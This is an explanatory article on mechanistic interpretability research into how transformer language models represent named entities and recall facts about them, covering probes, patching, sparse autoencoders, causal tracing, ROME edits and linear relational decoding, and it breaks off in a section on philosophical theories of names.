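# How language models represent specific named entities, and whether different models agree

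## What does it mean for a language model to represent one particular thing?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A well-trained model continues "Barack Obama was born in" with "Hawaii". It needs no database to do this because its information about Obama is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. How does a name in the text produce activity inside the model that represents one particular man? And do two models trained separately by different companies represent him with the same sort of activity?

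### Entity, name, mention and representation

"The model represents Obama" can mean several things that are easy to confuse. An *entity* is one particular thing in the world that has a name, such as Barack Obama, Paris or the Eiffel Tower. Its *name* is a string of letters. A *mention* is one occurrence in a text of words that refer to the entity, so an article that uses "Obama" nine times for the former president contains nine mentions of him. The *entity representation* is the part of the model's internal activity at a mention that carries information about the entity.

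A name can refer to more than one entity. "Georgia" is a country in the Caucasus and also a US state, and "Obama" can be Barack or Michelle. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) calls this ambiguity and measures it by entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of a wording's uses that refer to entity $i$. Entropy is zero for a wording that always refers to the same entity and high for "Oxford", which refers to the place about as often as the university. The opposite problem is variability, where one entity has several names, as when "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" refer to the same rugby team. If a model had identical activity for both Georgias, it would represent only the name.

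### Following a name through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design as a running sum. This is the easiest way to picture a transformer when tracking a name, such as "The Eiffel Tower" in the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

A tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A statistical procedure picks that vocabulary before training, without regard for meaning, so the cuts can look silly. In Llama 2-7B, an older open model from Meta that many of these experiments use, "Eiffel Tower" becomes "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that the same tokenizer cuts "northeastern" into "n", "ort",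 "he" and "astern".

Each token has an entry in a lookup table, a vector of 4,096 numbers in Llama 2-7B. That vector starts off the *residual stream* at the token's position. The model's 32 layers then update the stream by adding to it, twice per layer:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}^{\ell}(x_{\le i}^{\ell-1}), \qquad x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

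where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ (normalisation steps left out).

The attention term is the combined output of several *attention heads*, the only parts of the model that move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight $a_{ij}$ to the current position $i$ and every earlier position $j$, then computes a weighted sum of their transformed residual streams, $\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W$. This lets information about "Eiffel" reach the position of "Tower".

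The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, define an *MLP neuron* as a pair of vectors, one that detects a pattern in the residual stream and one that the neuron writes back:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_u g(x\cdot w_u^{\text{in}})\,w_u^{\text{out}}$$

with $g$ a fixed nonlinear function. A neuron whose detector fits the Eiffel Tower pattern could, in principle, write something like "in Paris". After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream at the end of the text into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Paris" should come out on top.

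### Why the last token matters

Because the attention sum includes only positions with $j\le i$, no position receives information from later ones. Feucht and colleagues give the example of the Space Needle, in Seattle. At "Space", the text could still continue as "Space Jam" or "Space Station", so the model can't infer Seattle from the name until "Needle" arrives. Researchers usually take the entity representation from the last token of a name because it is the first position where all the pieces are available together. This is a rule of thumb, and Feucht and colleagues note that "The", "E", "iff" may already be enough to identify the Eiffel Tower.

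Most names need this assembly. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) found that 87% of the name mentions in a standard news dataset take two or more tokens. They also tested whether a model could write out a full name when given only the vector from the name's last token and a trained prompt. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences, so models do process names differently from arbitrary sequences. When the models could also copy from the original sentence, the figure rose to 93%. How common a name was affected the results more than how many tokens it had.

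The last token's vector often lacks the complete wording of a name, but it may still represent the entity. When Morand and colleagues averaged the vectors over all tokens of a name, the wording became easier to recover, but a simple linear map from landmarks to their countries worked less well. The model seems to represent the spelling of a name separately from the knowledge about its bearer, and the last token is the better place to look for that knowledge.

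The lookup table gives the token "Georgia" the same vector whether the writer meant the country or the state, and Sakata and colleagues accordingly found mentions of the two mixed together at layer 0 of Llama 2-7B. By layer 8 they formed separate clusters. Over many ambiguous names, a score for how cleanly each entity's mentions cluster rose from 0.38 to 0.87 between those layers. Two choices in the method make the model look slightly better. The researchers fed in every sentence twice and measured the second copy, because otherwise a clue that follows the name ("Georgia borders Armenia") could not affect the activity at the name. They also compressed the activity to 20 dimensions with a technique that uses the entity labels to pick dimensions that separate the entities. Fixed word vectors that ignore context did markedly worse after the same compression, so the compression alone does not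 explain the separation.

### The tools and what they can show

Philosophers have a weak requirement for representation and several stronger ones. The weak one, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) traces to Fred Dretske, is that a system can represent the world only if it carries information about the world. A stronger requirement is that the system also uses that information. The tools below differ mainly in which of these requirements they can test.

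A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activity. The researcher collects residual-stream vectors at many mentions, labels each with the property of interest (such as country or state), fits a weighted sum of the numbers that predicts the label, and tests it on mentions held back from the fitting. Success shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something else that correlates with the label: a probe for Georgia the country might really detect text about the Caucasus. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar case, in which probes for the truth of sentences failed on negated ones. It argues that a successful probe still establishes a correlation, and that consistent failure is strong evidence that the information is absent, though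 this evidence can be overturned. For example, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the earlier tokens of a name from its last position, and accuracy fell sharply within the first layers, yet Morand and colleagues, working with other models, recovered full names from middle layers. Perhaps the earlier tokens survive in a form that a linear probe misses, or perhaps the model rebuilds the wording from the identity of the entity, which would fit the better results for common names.

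**Activation patching** tests whether a model uses the information a component carries. It runs the model on two texts, copying the activity of a single component from the first run into the second. If the second run's output moves towards the first's, the component carried information that affects the output. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) used this method to study how a model reassembles a word that has been split into pieces. Busigin and Pinter forced Llama 2-7B to read "poor" as "po" + "or" and "error" as "err" + "or". The model recovers *poor* well from its pieces and *error* badly. When they copied the attention output at "or" in layer 1 (counting from 0) from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the late-layer activity moved towards *poor*. Across 6,409 such pairs, which share the second piece but differ in the first, this patch closed 53% of the gap between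 the two runs. In pairs that share the first piece but differ in the second, the same patch closed only 1%, while patching the MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings the earlier piece forward, and the MLP combines it with the local one. They found this pattern in all twelve models they tried.

It is reasonable to guess that models combine the tokens of "Eiffel Tower" in the same way, but this experiment could not check that because Busigin and Pinter needed a one-token version of each word for comparison, and multi-token names have none. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) likewise reports that models combine word pieces at the last token, in early to middle layers. The best evidence linking these findings to names is that Feucht and colleagues saw the same loss of token information for multi-token words and names.

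A patching result may not hold beyond the pair of texts the researcher chose. Patching in zeros or noise can also push a model into states that ordinary text never produces. Ferrando and colleagues warn that later components sometimes compensate for the damage, which can make an important component appear to have little effect.

**Steering** changes a model's activity during a run, typically by adding a direction $u$ to the residual stream, $x \leftarrow x+\alpha u$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In 2024 Anthropic amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers began to centre on the bridge. Steering can also target a single neuron. Yona and colleagues multiplied the output of one neuron in the open model Qwen2.5-7B by −3, and a score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed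 at 0.996. Steering shows that a direction can drive behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. The settings are also often extreme. A factor of −3, for example, reverses a neuron's usual output and triples its strength, which is a larger change than silencing the neuron.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) serves to find directions when nobody knows in advance which to look for. The motivating idea is that a model packs more concepts into its residual stream than the stream has dimensions, with only a few active at a time. The SAE is a second, small network that learns to rewrite each activity vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

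$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x)=\text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + b_i)$$

Each entry, or *SAE latent*, has a direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i(x)$, which the ReLU function sets to zero when the sum inside it is negative. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\|d_i\|$. The penalty keeps most strengths at zero.

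Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The Golden Gate Bridge direction came from these SAEs. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, and weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist sights. Anthropic reported that the latent also responds to pictures of the bridge and to mentions in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, which is good evidence that it tracks more than the bridge's English name.

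An SAE offers candidates, but the usual scores do little to show that they are correct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare. Each design explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common, and the best recovered 43%. On real models, SAEs with parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. SAE dictionaries can also be incomplete. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that larger dictionaries contain latents with information that smaller ones miss. Most entities are rare, so a missing latent for a small town is very weak evidence that the model has no information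 about it.

### Why a unique object is a hard case

Text about dogs describes many dogs of different sizes, colours and temperaments. This variation helps a learner separate what is true of dogs in general from what is true of a particular dog. A *unique object*, a thing considered as the only one of its kind that matters, does not provide this variation. There is one Eiffel Tower, with one site and one history. (Replicas exist, but people call them replicas.) No text describes a second original in Lyon, so "is the Eiffel Tower" and "is the famous iron tower in Paris" always describe the same object.

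*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if two features always occur together in the data, SAEs cannot reliably separate them using any training objective based on reconstruction alone, without extra assumptions. This limit may not apply to the language model itself, which is trained to predict text, because text about the tower varies. For example, one page gives its height and another describes a marriage proposal at the top. Still, a million mentions of the tower all refer to one tower, while a million mentions of dogs refer to a great many dogs. This difference also matters for agreement between models. The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that many different minds in the same world learn approximately the same concepts, but it relies on information that repeats across many parts of the world, and it is not obvious what repeats when there is only one of the thing.

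## How does a model get from a name to facts about its bearer?

A language model that reads "The Space Needle is located in the city of" should continue with "Seattle". Researchers who study factual recall split such a fact into a *subject* (the entity, here the Space Needle), a *relation* (being located in a city) and an *attribute* (Seattle). The answer has to appear several tokens after the name, so the model must find the information and move it to the end of the prompt.

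Researchers worked out an account of this process in 2022 and 2023, mostly using two open models that are now old and small: GPT-2 XL (2019; 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (2021; 6 billion parameters, 28 layers). In this account, attention in the first few layers gathers the pieces of the name at its last token. MLPs in the early and middle layers then add information about the Space Needle at that position, a step called *subject enrichment*. Information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt, "of", where attention heads then read the city from the enriched position and write it into the residual stream for output.

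Enrichment can't depend on a question that comes after the name. The activity at "Needle" is the same whether the question is about the tower's city, height or architect, so the model has to load many facts about the Space Needle at once and select from them later.

### Causal tracing

The first strong evidence for this account came from a form of activation patching called causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran the same prompt three times:

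1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save all its activity.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle", which mostly destroys the name.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one saved residual-stream state, at one position and one layer.

If the answer comes back, the restored state carried the information that the noise had destroyed. The size of the effect is

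$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a GPT-J trace in which the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The new finding was that restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states just before the output also had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its answer directly from them.

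Meng and colleagues then restored only one kind of component at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Such traces usually restore several neighbouring layers together, so they identify a band of layers rather than a single layer. When the researchers restored an early state at the name but held the MLPs at that position to their corrupted outputs, the early state lost its effect. Restoring the name therefore seems to help little until the middle MLPs have processed it.

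From this they proposed that the middle MLPs work as a key-value memory. The key is the pattern for a subject, and the value is the MLP's output, which encodes stored properties of that subject. In this account, attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact.

### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of location

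If an MLP stores the Seattle fact, it should be possible to rewrite it there. Meng and colleagues built a method for this, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the MLP's second weight matrix $W$ as a table that turns keys into values, and makes the smallest disturbance that gives one key $k_*$ a new value $v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

Here $k_*$ is the MLP's average internal activity at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of short texts. The vector $v_*$, found by optimisation, makes the model answer "Paris". The matrix $C$ records how keys usually vary, which protects other entries, and $\Lambda$ is the correction that makes the second equation hold.

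GPT-2 XL scored the false attribute higher than the true one after almost every edit, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. Related subjects mostly kept their own facts, with the original attribute still scoring higher for 75.4% of them, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. Edits generalised best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, the same locations Meng and colleagues had identified with causal tracing, and they took this as confirmation of the tracing results.

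That agreement holds only on average. Hase and colleagues checked it fact by fact, on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Edits did not work better at layers where the trace for that fact was strong, as they should if tracing locates the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Even when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, the choice of layer still mattered far more than the trace.

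ROME scored 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in edit success for tracing to predict. But these near-ceiling scores strengthen the objection. If edits work almost everywhere, a successful edit is very weak evidence of where the fact was before. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, mention as one possible reason that ROME may just add a "loud" fact. If so, the new signal drowns out the old one without replacing it.

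The tracing result still holds as a finding about the model's activity, since restoring the state at "Needle" brings back "Seattle". The claim that the Seattle fact is stored in the weights of particular middle layers is weaker.

### Subject enrichment

Causal tracing shows that the state at the last subject token matters, but not what it contains. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied its contents in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 questions per model that the model answered correctly. They applied the model's output matrix to the residual stream at that token, as if the model were about to produce the next word from it, and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, the list includes "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". For "Sukarno", the first president of Indonesia,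 it includes "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so some of the contents are only loosely associated with the subject.

To measure this, they calculated what share of the 50 tokens appear among the less common words in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When they averaged the raw token vectors of a name, the share was about 4% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. At the last subject token, it rose layer by layer to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, the share was much lower at every other position they checked.

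Geva and colleagues also looked for the source of the added information by setting the outputs of ten consecutive MLP or attention layers to zero at that token. Removing early MLPs lowered the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while removing attention lowered it by less than 30%. The output matrix gives only an approximate reading of early layers, which could exaggerate the rise, but they doubt that this explains the whole trend because the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. Zeroing ten layers is also a crude intervention, but the gap between MLPs and attention is too large for that alone to explain.

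Geva and colleagues concluded that the information comes from many MLPs, beginning with the early ones. The layers they found important are lower than the ones Meng and colleagues emphasised.

### Why "Michael Jordan" needs an AND

The term "enrichment" describes a result, but doesn't explain how the model's weights produce it. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind tried to explain this for one narrow kind of fact: whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. The team studied Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using about 1,500 athletes and concentrating on names of two tokens.

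They first reduced the model to the parts this task needs. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the surname's position and adds its vector to the surname's. Five MLPs, in layers 2 to 6, turn this sum into a state from which a linear readout recovers the athlete's sport. The reduced model gave the correct sport for 86% of athletes.

The sum creates a problem. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. Suppose a neuron detects basketball players by checking whether $w\cdot x$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$, where $x$ is the sum of the two name vectors. Then

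$$w\cdot(\text{Michael}+\text{Jordan}) + w\cdot(\text{Tim}+\text{Duncan}) = w\cdot(\text{Michael}+\text{Duncan}) + w\cdot(\text{Tim}+\text{Jordan}).$$

If "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" both exceed the threshold, the left side is greater than $2\theta$. The right side must be too, so the neuron also fires for at least one of the mixtures, "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan". To accept both players and reject both mixtures, the model needs an AND, a response to "Michael" and "Jordan" together that neither token produces alone. One neuron can compute it as $\text{ReLU}(\text{is\_Michael}+\text{is\_Jordan}-1)$, which is 1 when both tokens are present and 0 otherwise. Recognizing "Space Needle" takes the same kind of AND.

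Two experiments counted against the simple hypothesis that many neurons each compute such an AND for some set of athletes and output all the facts the model stores about them. If that were true, the five MLPs should work independently, but cutting the connections between them damaged recall, especially connections from layer 2. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about one athlete. To test this, the team replaced each neuron's output with its average and measured the effect on recall of nine facts about Michael Jordan, including his sport, his college state and his role in *Space Jam*. Neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The only exception was a moderate overlap between two dates, his NBA draft and an Olympic appearance.

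A third test measured how far each neuron behaves like an AND gate. For a response $E$, the team computed

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{other Jordans}) - E(\text{other Michaels}) + E(\text{other names}),$$

which is zero if the two tokens merely add and positive if the neuron responds specially to the pair. Among neurons that help to write out the sport, the neuron's own nonlinearity typically accounted for only about 23% of this quantity. Earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

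The team considered a two-stage process of hashing and lookup. Early MLPs would scramble each name into a code unlike that of any other name, even one that shares a token, and later MLPs would map the codes to sports. However, a linear probe for the sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5, whereas pure scrambling would make the sport unreadable in the early layers. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones from the beginning, which scrambling alone would not do. Partial hashing remains possible, since the MLPs broke up the additive structure by about 60–70%, but the team found it very hard to test.

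They did find one neuron in layer 5 that separates baseball players from the rest with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing its output with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to "External" in Wikipedia's "External links". The team judged that it had mostly failed to explain the computation. With only 1,500 facts and about 50,000 neurons in the five layers, many explanations could fit. The single neuron for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B suggests that lookup may be more concentrated for very famous entities.

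### From the enriched name to the answer

The information must then move from "Needle" to "of" through attention. Geva and colleagues tested when this happens by blocking attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt, which contains the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore tends to reach the last position before information about the subject, even when the prompt mentions the subject first.

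They then examined the output of attention at the last position. They call it an extraction when the top-scoring token in a layer's output matches the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer extracted the answer for 68.2% of the questions, and at least one MLP layer did so for 31.3%. When the last position could attend only to itself and the last subject token, attention still extracted the answer for 44.4% of questions. When it could not attend to the subject at all, the figure was 30.2%, so the model must have other ways of reaching the right word.

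Attention selects which information to copy from the name, rather than simply passing on whatever is most prominent there. At the point of extraction, the answer's average rank in the subject's own state was 999.5, in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A few very bad ranks can inflate an average, so the typical case may be less extreme. Still, the attention layer puts first a token that was often far down the list.

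Selection also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's states with their early-layer versions before the attention layers read them, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Doing the same to the other tokens' states did less damage, so those tokens are ready much earlier. Attention may also store some of the knowledge in its weights, rather than only moving facts stored in the MLPs. In 30% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head directly link a token of the subject's name to the answer.

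Chughtai and colleagues examined individual attention heads in Pythia-2.8B on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Because the residual stream is a sum and the output scores are nearly a linear function of it, they could calculate how much each head adds to the score for "Italy". A head's output is also a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so they could split its contribution into a part from the subject and a part from the relation.

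They called a head a *subject head* if the part of its effect that came from the subject was on average more than ten times the part from the relation. Such heads read properties from the enriched name and are largely unaffected by the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score for "basketball". *Relation heads* have the opposite ratio, and they raise the scores of many countries without favouring the right one. *Mixed heads* draw on both sources. The MLPs at the last position act much like relation heads, raising the scores of a whole category of answers.

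A model can produce the answer by combining several components, even if none of them could produce it alone. For the Space Needle, one group of components would raise the scores of Seattle and other things connected to the tower, while another would raise the scores of Seattle, Chicago and Boston, so only Seattle's score is raised by both. Chughtai and colleagues compare this with testing whether a number is divisible by 6. If a number gets one point for being divisible by 2 and another for being divisible by 3, and 1.5 is then subtracted, only multiples of 6 end up above zero.

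In the earlier account, the relation acts mainly as a query that selects from the subject's properties. Here it also directly raises the scores of possible answers. That could explain part of the 30% of extractions that Geva and colleagues still saw without access to the subject, because raising the scores of cities in general will sometimes put the right city on top. The evidence comes from a small, handwritten set of prompts for which the correct answer was already among the model's top ten. Early checks suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

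The route from name to fact runs in one direction, such as from the Space Needle to Seattle. Meng and colleagues found that editing the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, so changing both takes two edits. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this one-way route partly explains the reversal curse, the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail on "B is A".

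### Reading a relation with one linear map

Everything from the enriched name to the answer involves many layers and heads, but the overall effect can be surprisingly simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, replaced it with a single formula per relation:

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

where $s$ is the residual stream at the last subject token and the output stands in for the model's final state. They did not train $W_r$. They took eight examples of the relation, computed how a small change in $s$ changes the final state, and averaged the resulting matrices. The constant $b_r$ comes from the same examples, and $\beta$ corrects for a tendency to underestimate the size of the change.

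They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, with further results for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. For 48% of the relations, the formula reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. It did much worse on the raw token vectors, before enrichment. For "plays the sport of", it worked at layers 7 through 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly, perhaps because later layers replace information about the name with predictions of the next word. This is a good reason to take entity representations from the middle of a network.

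The map can also be inverted to change the model's answer. Miles Davis played the trumpet and Cat Stevens played the guitar. Hernandez and colleagues used the inverse of $W_r$ to calculate a change to the state at "Miles Davis" that should make GPT-J answer "guitar". Such edits worked about as well as inserting the other person's entire state, and they often worked even for relations where the formula predicted poorly. So the model uses the directions that the formula identifies.

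The linear map can also recover facts missing from the model's answer. The researchers gave GPT-J prompts that repeat a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, before asking for the capital. GPT-J ranked the right answer first only 2% of the time. The linear map, applied to the representation of the subject at its last mention, ranked it first 54% of the time. This shows that the entity representation often still carried the fact when the output followed the false prompt.

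The linear formula works poorly for some relations. For company CEOs, it matched the model in no more than 6% of cases, although GPT-J correctly names the heads of 69 companies. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in the newer OLMo-3-7B, with 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. They suspected that the difference depends less on the relation than on what the name already brings up in the model. To test this, they built a readout from the neutral prompt "… is known for", which specifies no particular relation, and measured how highly it ranks the model's answer. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the linear formula's success, and it also predicted success in six other models.

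A fact is easy to read linearly if it is already prominent in the entity representation. The fact that a tower stands in Seattle is probably prominent, but the name of a singer's father usually isn't. Some relations score well for other reasons. A linear map guesses gender from a first name very well, though no name is "known for" its gender, because there are only two answers to choose from. Scoring only the first token of an answer also inflates the scores for some relations. When Rohweder and colleagues asked for people's universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people.

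### Geometric factual recall

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why facts are linearly readable. It proposes that training can put the facts into the subject vectors, and that the rest of the network only has to select from them. Earlier theories of storage in transformers had mostly treated the weights as an associative memory that links random, unstructured subject vectors to attribute vectors. Such a memory needs a number of weights roughly proportional to the number of facts, which is $NR$ for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations.

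They prove that this is possible in a simplified setting, where each subject is a single token and each relation pairs subjects with attributes at random. Give every attribute $a$ a code $v_a$ of $6\log_2 N$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, such that no two codes are too similar. If $g_r(i)$ is the attribute of subject $i$ under relation $r$, the subject's vector is a stack of its answers:

$$x_i = (v_{g_1(i)},\; v_{g_2(i)},\; \dots,\; v_{g_R(i)},\; 0)$$

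The token for relation $j$ contributes only the number $j$, in the last slot. Attention adds the two vectors together. An MLP then computes

$$h=\sum_{\ell=1}^{R}\Big(\big[v_{g_\ell(i)}-2|\ell-j|\big]_+-\big[-v_{g_\ell(i)}-2|\ell-j|\big]_+\Big)$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ sets negative entries to zero. In the block with $\ell=j$ nothing is subtracted, and the two terms give back $v_{g_j(i)}$ exactly. In every other block at least 2 is subtracted from entries that are at most 1, so everything becomes zero. Only the requested attribute is left.

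Each vector needs $6R\log_2 N+1$ entries, and the MLP's width grows at the same rate, so both grow slowly with $N$. But there are $N$ subject vectors, so the table of vectors holds about $6NR\log_2 N$ numbers, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total parameter count is similar. The facts are now stored in the vectors rather than in the MLP.

Training produces solutions of this kind. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, the construction would use vectors of 1,153 entries, but trained networks recalled every fact with 128. When the researchers fixed the subject vectors at random values and trained only the rest, the networks needed 512 entries. The researchers also invented a new set of facts, froze the trained network, and calculated subject vectors that would encode the new facts in the old format. The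 frozen network recalled the new facts with substantial accuracy. An MLP that had memorised the original facts would have done no better than chance.

The network's errors are also consistent with this. When its vectors had only 48 entries, the network was 59% accurate, and 84% of its errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation. Chance would produce this kind of error 0.37% of the time, and it made up 39% of errors in networks with fixed random vectors and similar accuracy. The pattern closely resembles the subject heads in Pythia-2.8B that promote "basketball" when the question is about a country, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

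The theory also covers chains of facts, such as "the mother of the wife of $x$". To answer a chain of $k$ relations directly, the constructions need either an MLP whose width grows with $NR$ or vectors whose size grows with $R^k$. If the model writes out each intermediate person, vectors whose size is proportional to $R\log N+k$ are enough. Each written name is a new mention, from which the model retrieves that person's own set of facts.

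The evidence is weaker for real entities. Ravfogel and colleagues built a dataset of 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, with 42 relations. They trained linear probes on five models (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-4). Each probe used the model's hidden state at the name to predict its output vector for the first token of the answer, and was tested on entities outside its training set. The score is the average of one divided by the right answer's rank, so 1 means the right answer always ranked first. The score at the best layer was 0.69 for people, 0.56 for buildings and 0.44 for films. It was already 0.44 for people at layer 0, perhaps because a name alone is often enough to guess someone's gender or language.

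They repeated the test in three of the models with T-REx, a human-curated set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, using only facts that each model could recall. The probes were right for 53–55% of these, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. These results show that many attributes are linearly readable in current kinds of models, as they were in GPT-J, but not that the facts are stored geometrically. A model that stores facts in its MLP weights and writes them into the residual stream would pass the same test. The causal experiments cover only the small synthetic networks.

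The two accounts are fairly easy to combine. In the theory, each subject has its own row in the lookup table, but a real model has no row for "Space Needle", so its early layers must build the vector from "Space" and "Needle". As expected, the probes improve through the middle layers, which Ravfogel and colleagues take as consistent with subject enrichment. Rohweder and colleagues argue that both accounts can be true because lookup in the early and middle layers produces the enriched state, while the geometric account describes how a relation selects from it. Extraction by attention also fits the theorem, which has a version with no MLP in which each of $R$ attention heads copies out the block for one relation. The geometric account doesn't explain how the stack is built, which still requires the AND over tokens.

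## Does a model represent the individual, or only the name and a list of properties?

A model's activity when it processes "Barack Obama" supports correct answers about Hawaii, the presidency and Michelle Obama. This activity could be tracking at least three things. It could track only the *wording*, if the model has just learned what tends to follow that string of letters. It could track a *bundle* of attributes, such as being a man, a politician, born in Hawaii and president from 2009, with nothing further to tie them to one person. Or it could track the *individual*, in which case mentions of Obama produce activity that belongs together because they are mentions of him, even if they use different names or the model has some of his attributes wrong.

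For Obama, the individual is hard to tell apart from the name and list of properties, since only one famous man has the name and only he fits the list. In Ravfogel and colleagues' geometric construction, a subject's vector is just a stack of its attributes, and that is enough for perfect recall. But two subjects that shared every attribute would have the same vector.

### Gödel, Schmidt and the Waugh twins

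Philosophers have long argued about this question for human speakers. Gottlob Frege and later John Searle applied the bundle idea to words, explaining the meaning of a name through the descriptions that speakers associate with it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* summarises Searle's version, in which "Aristotle" means roughly a weighted list of alternatives, such as the teacher of Alexander, the most famous philosopher from Stagira and the author of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A speaker needs to know only some of them, and the name refers to whoever fits.

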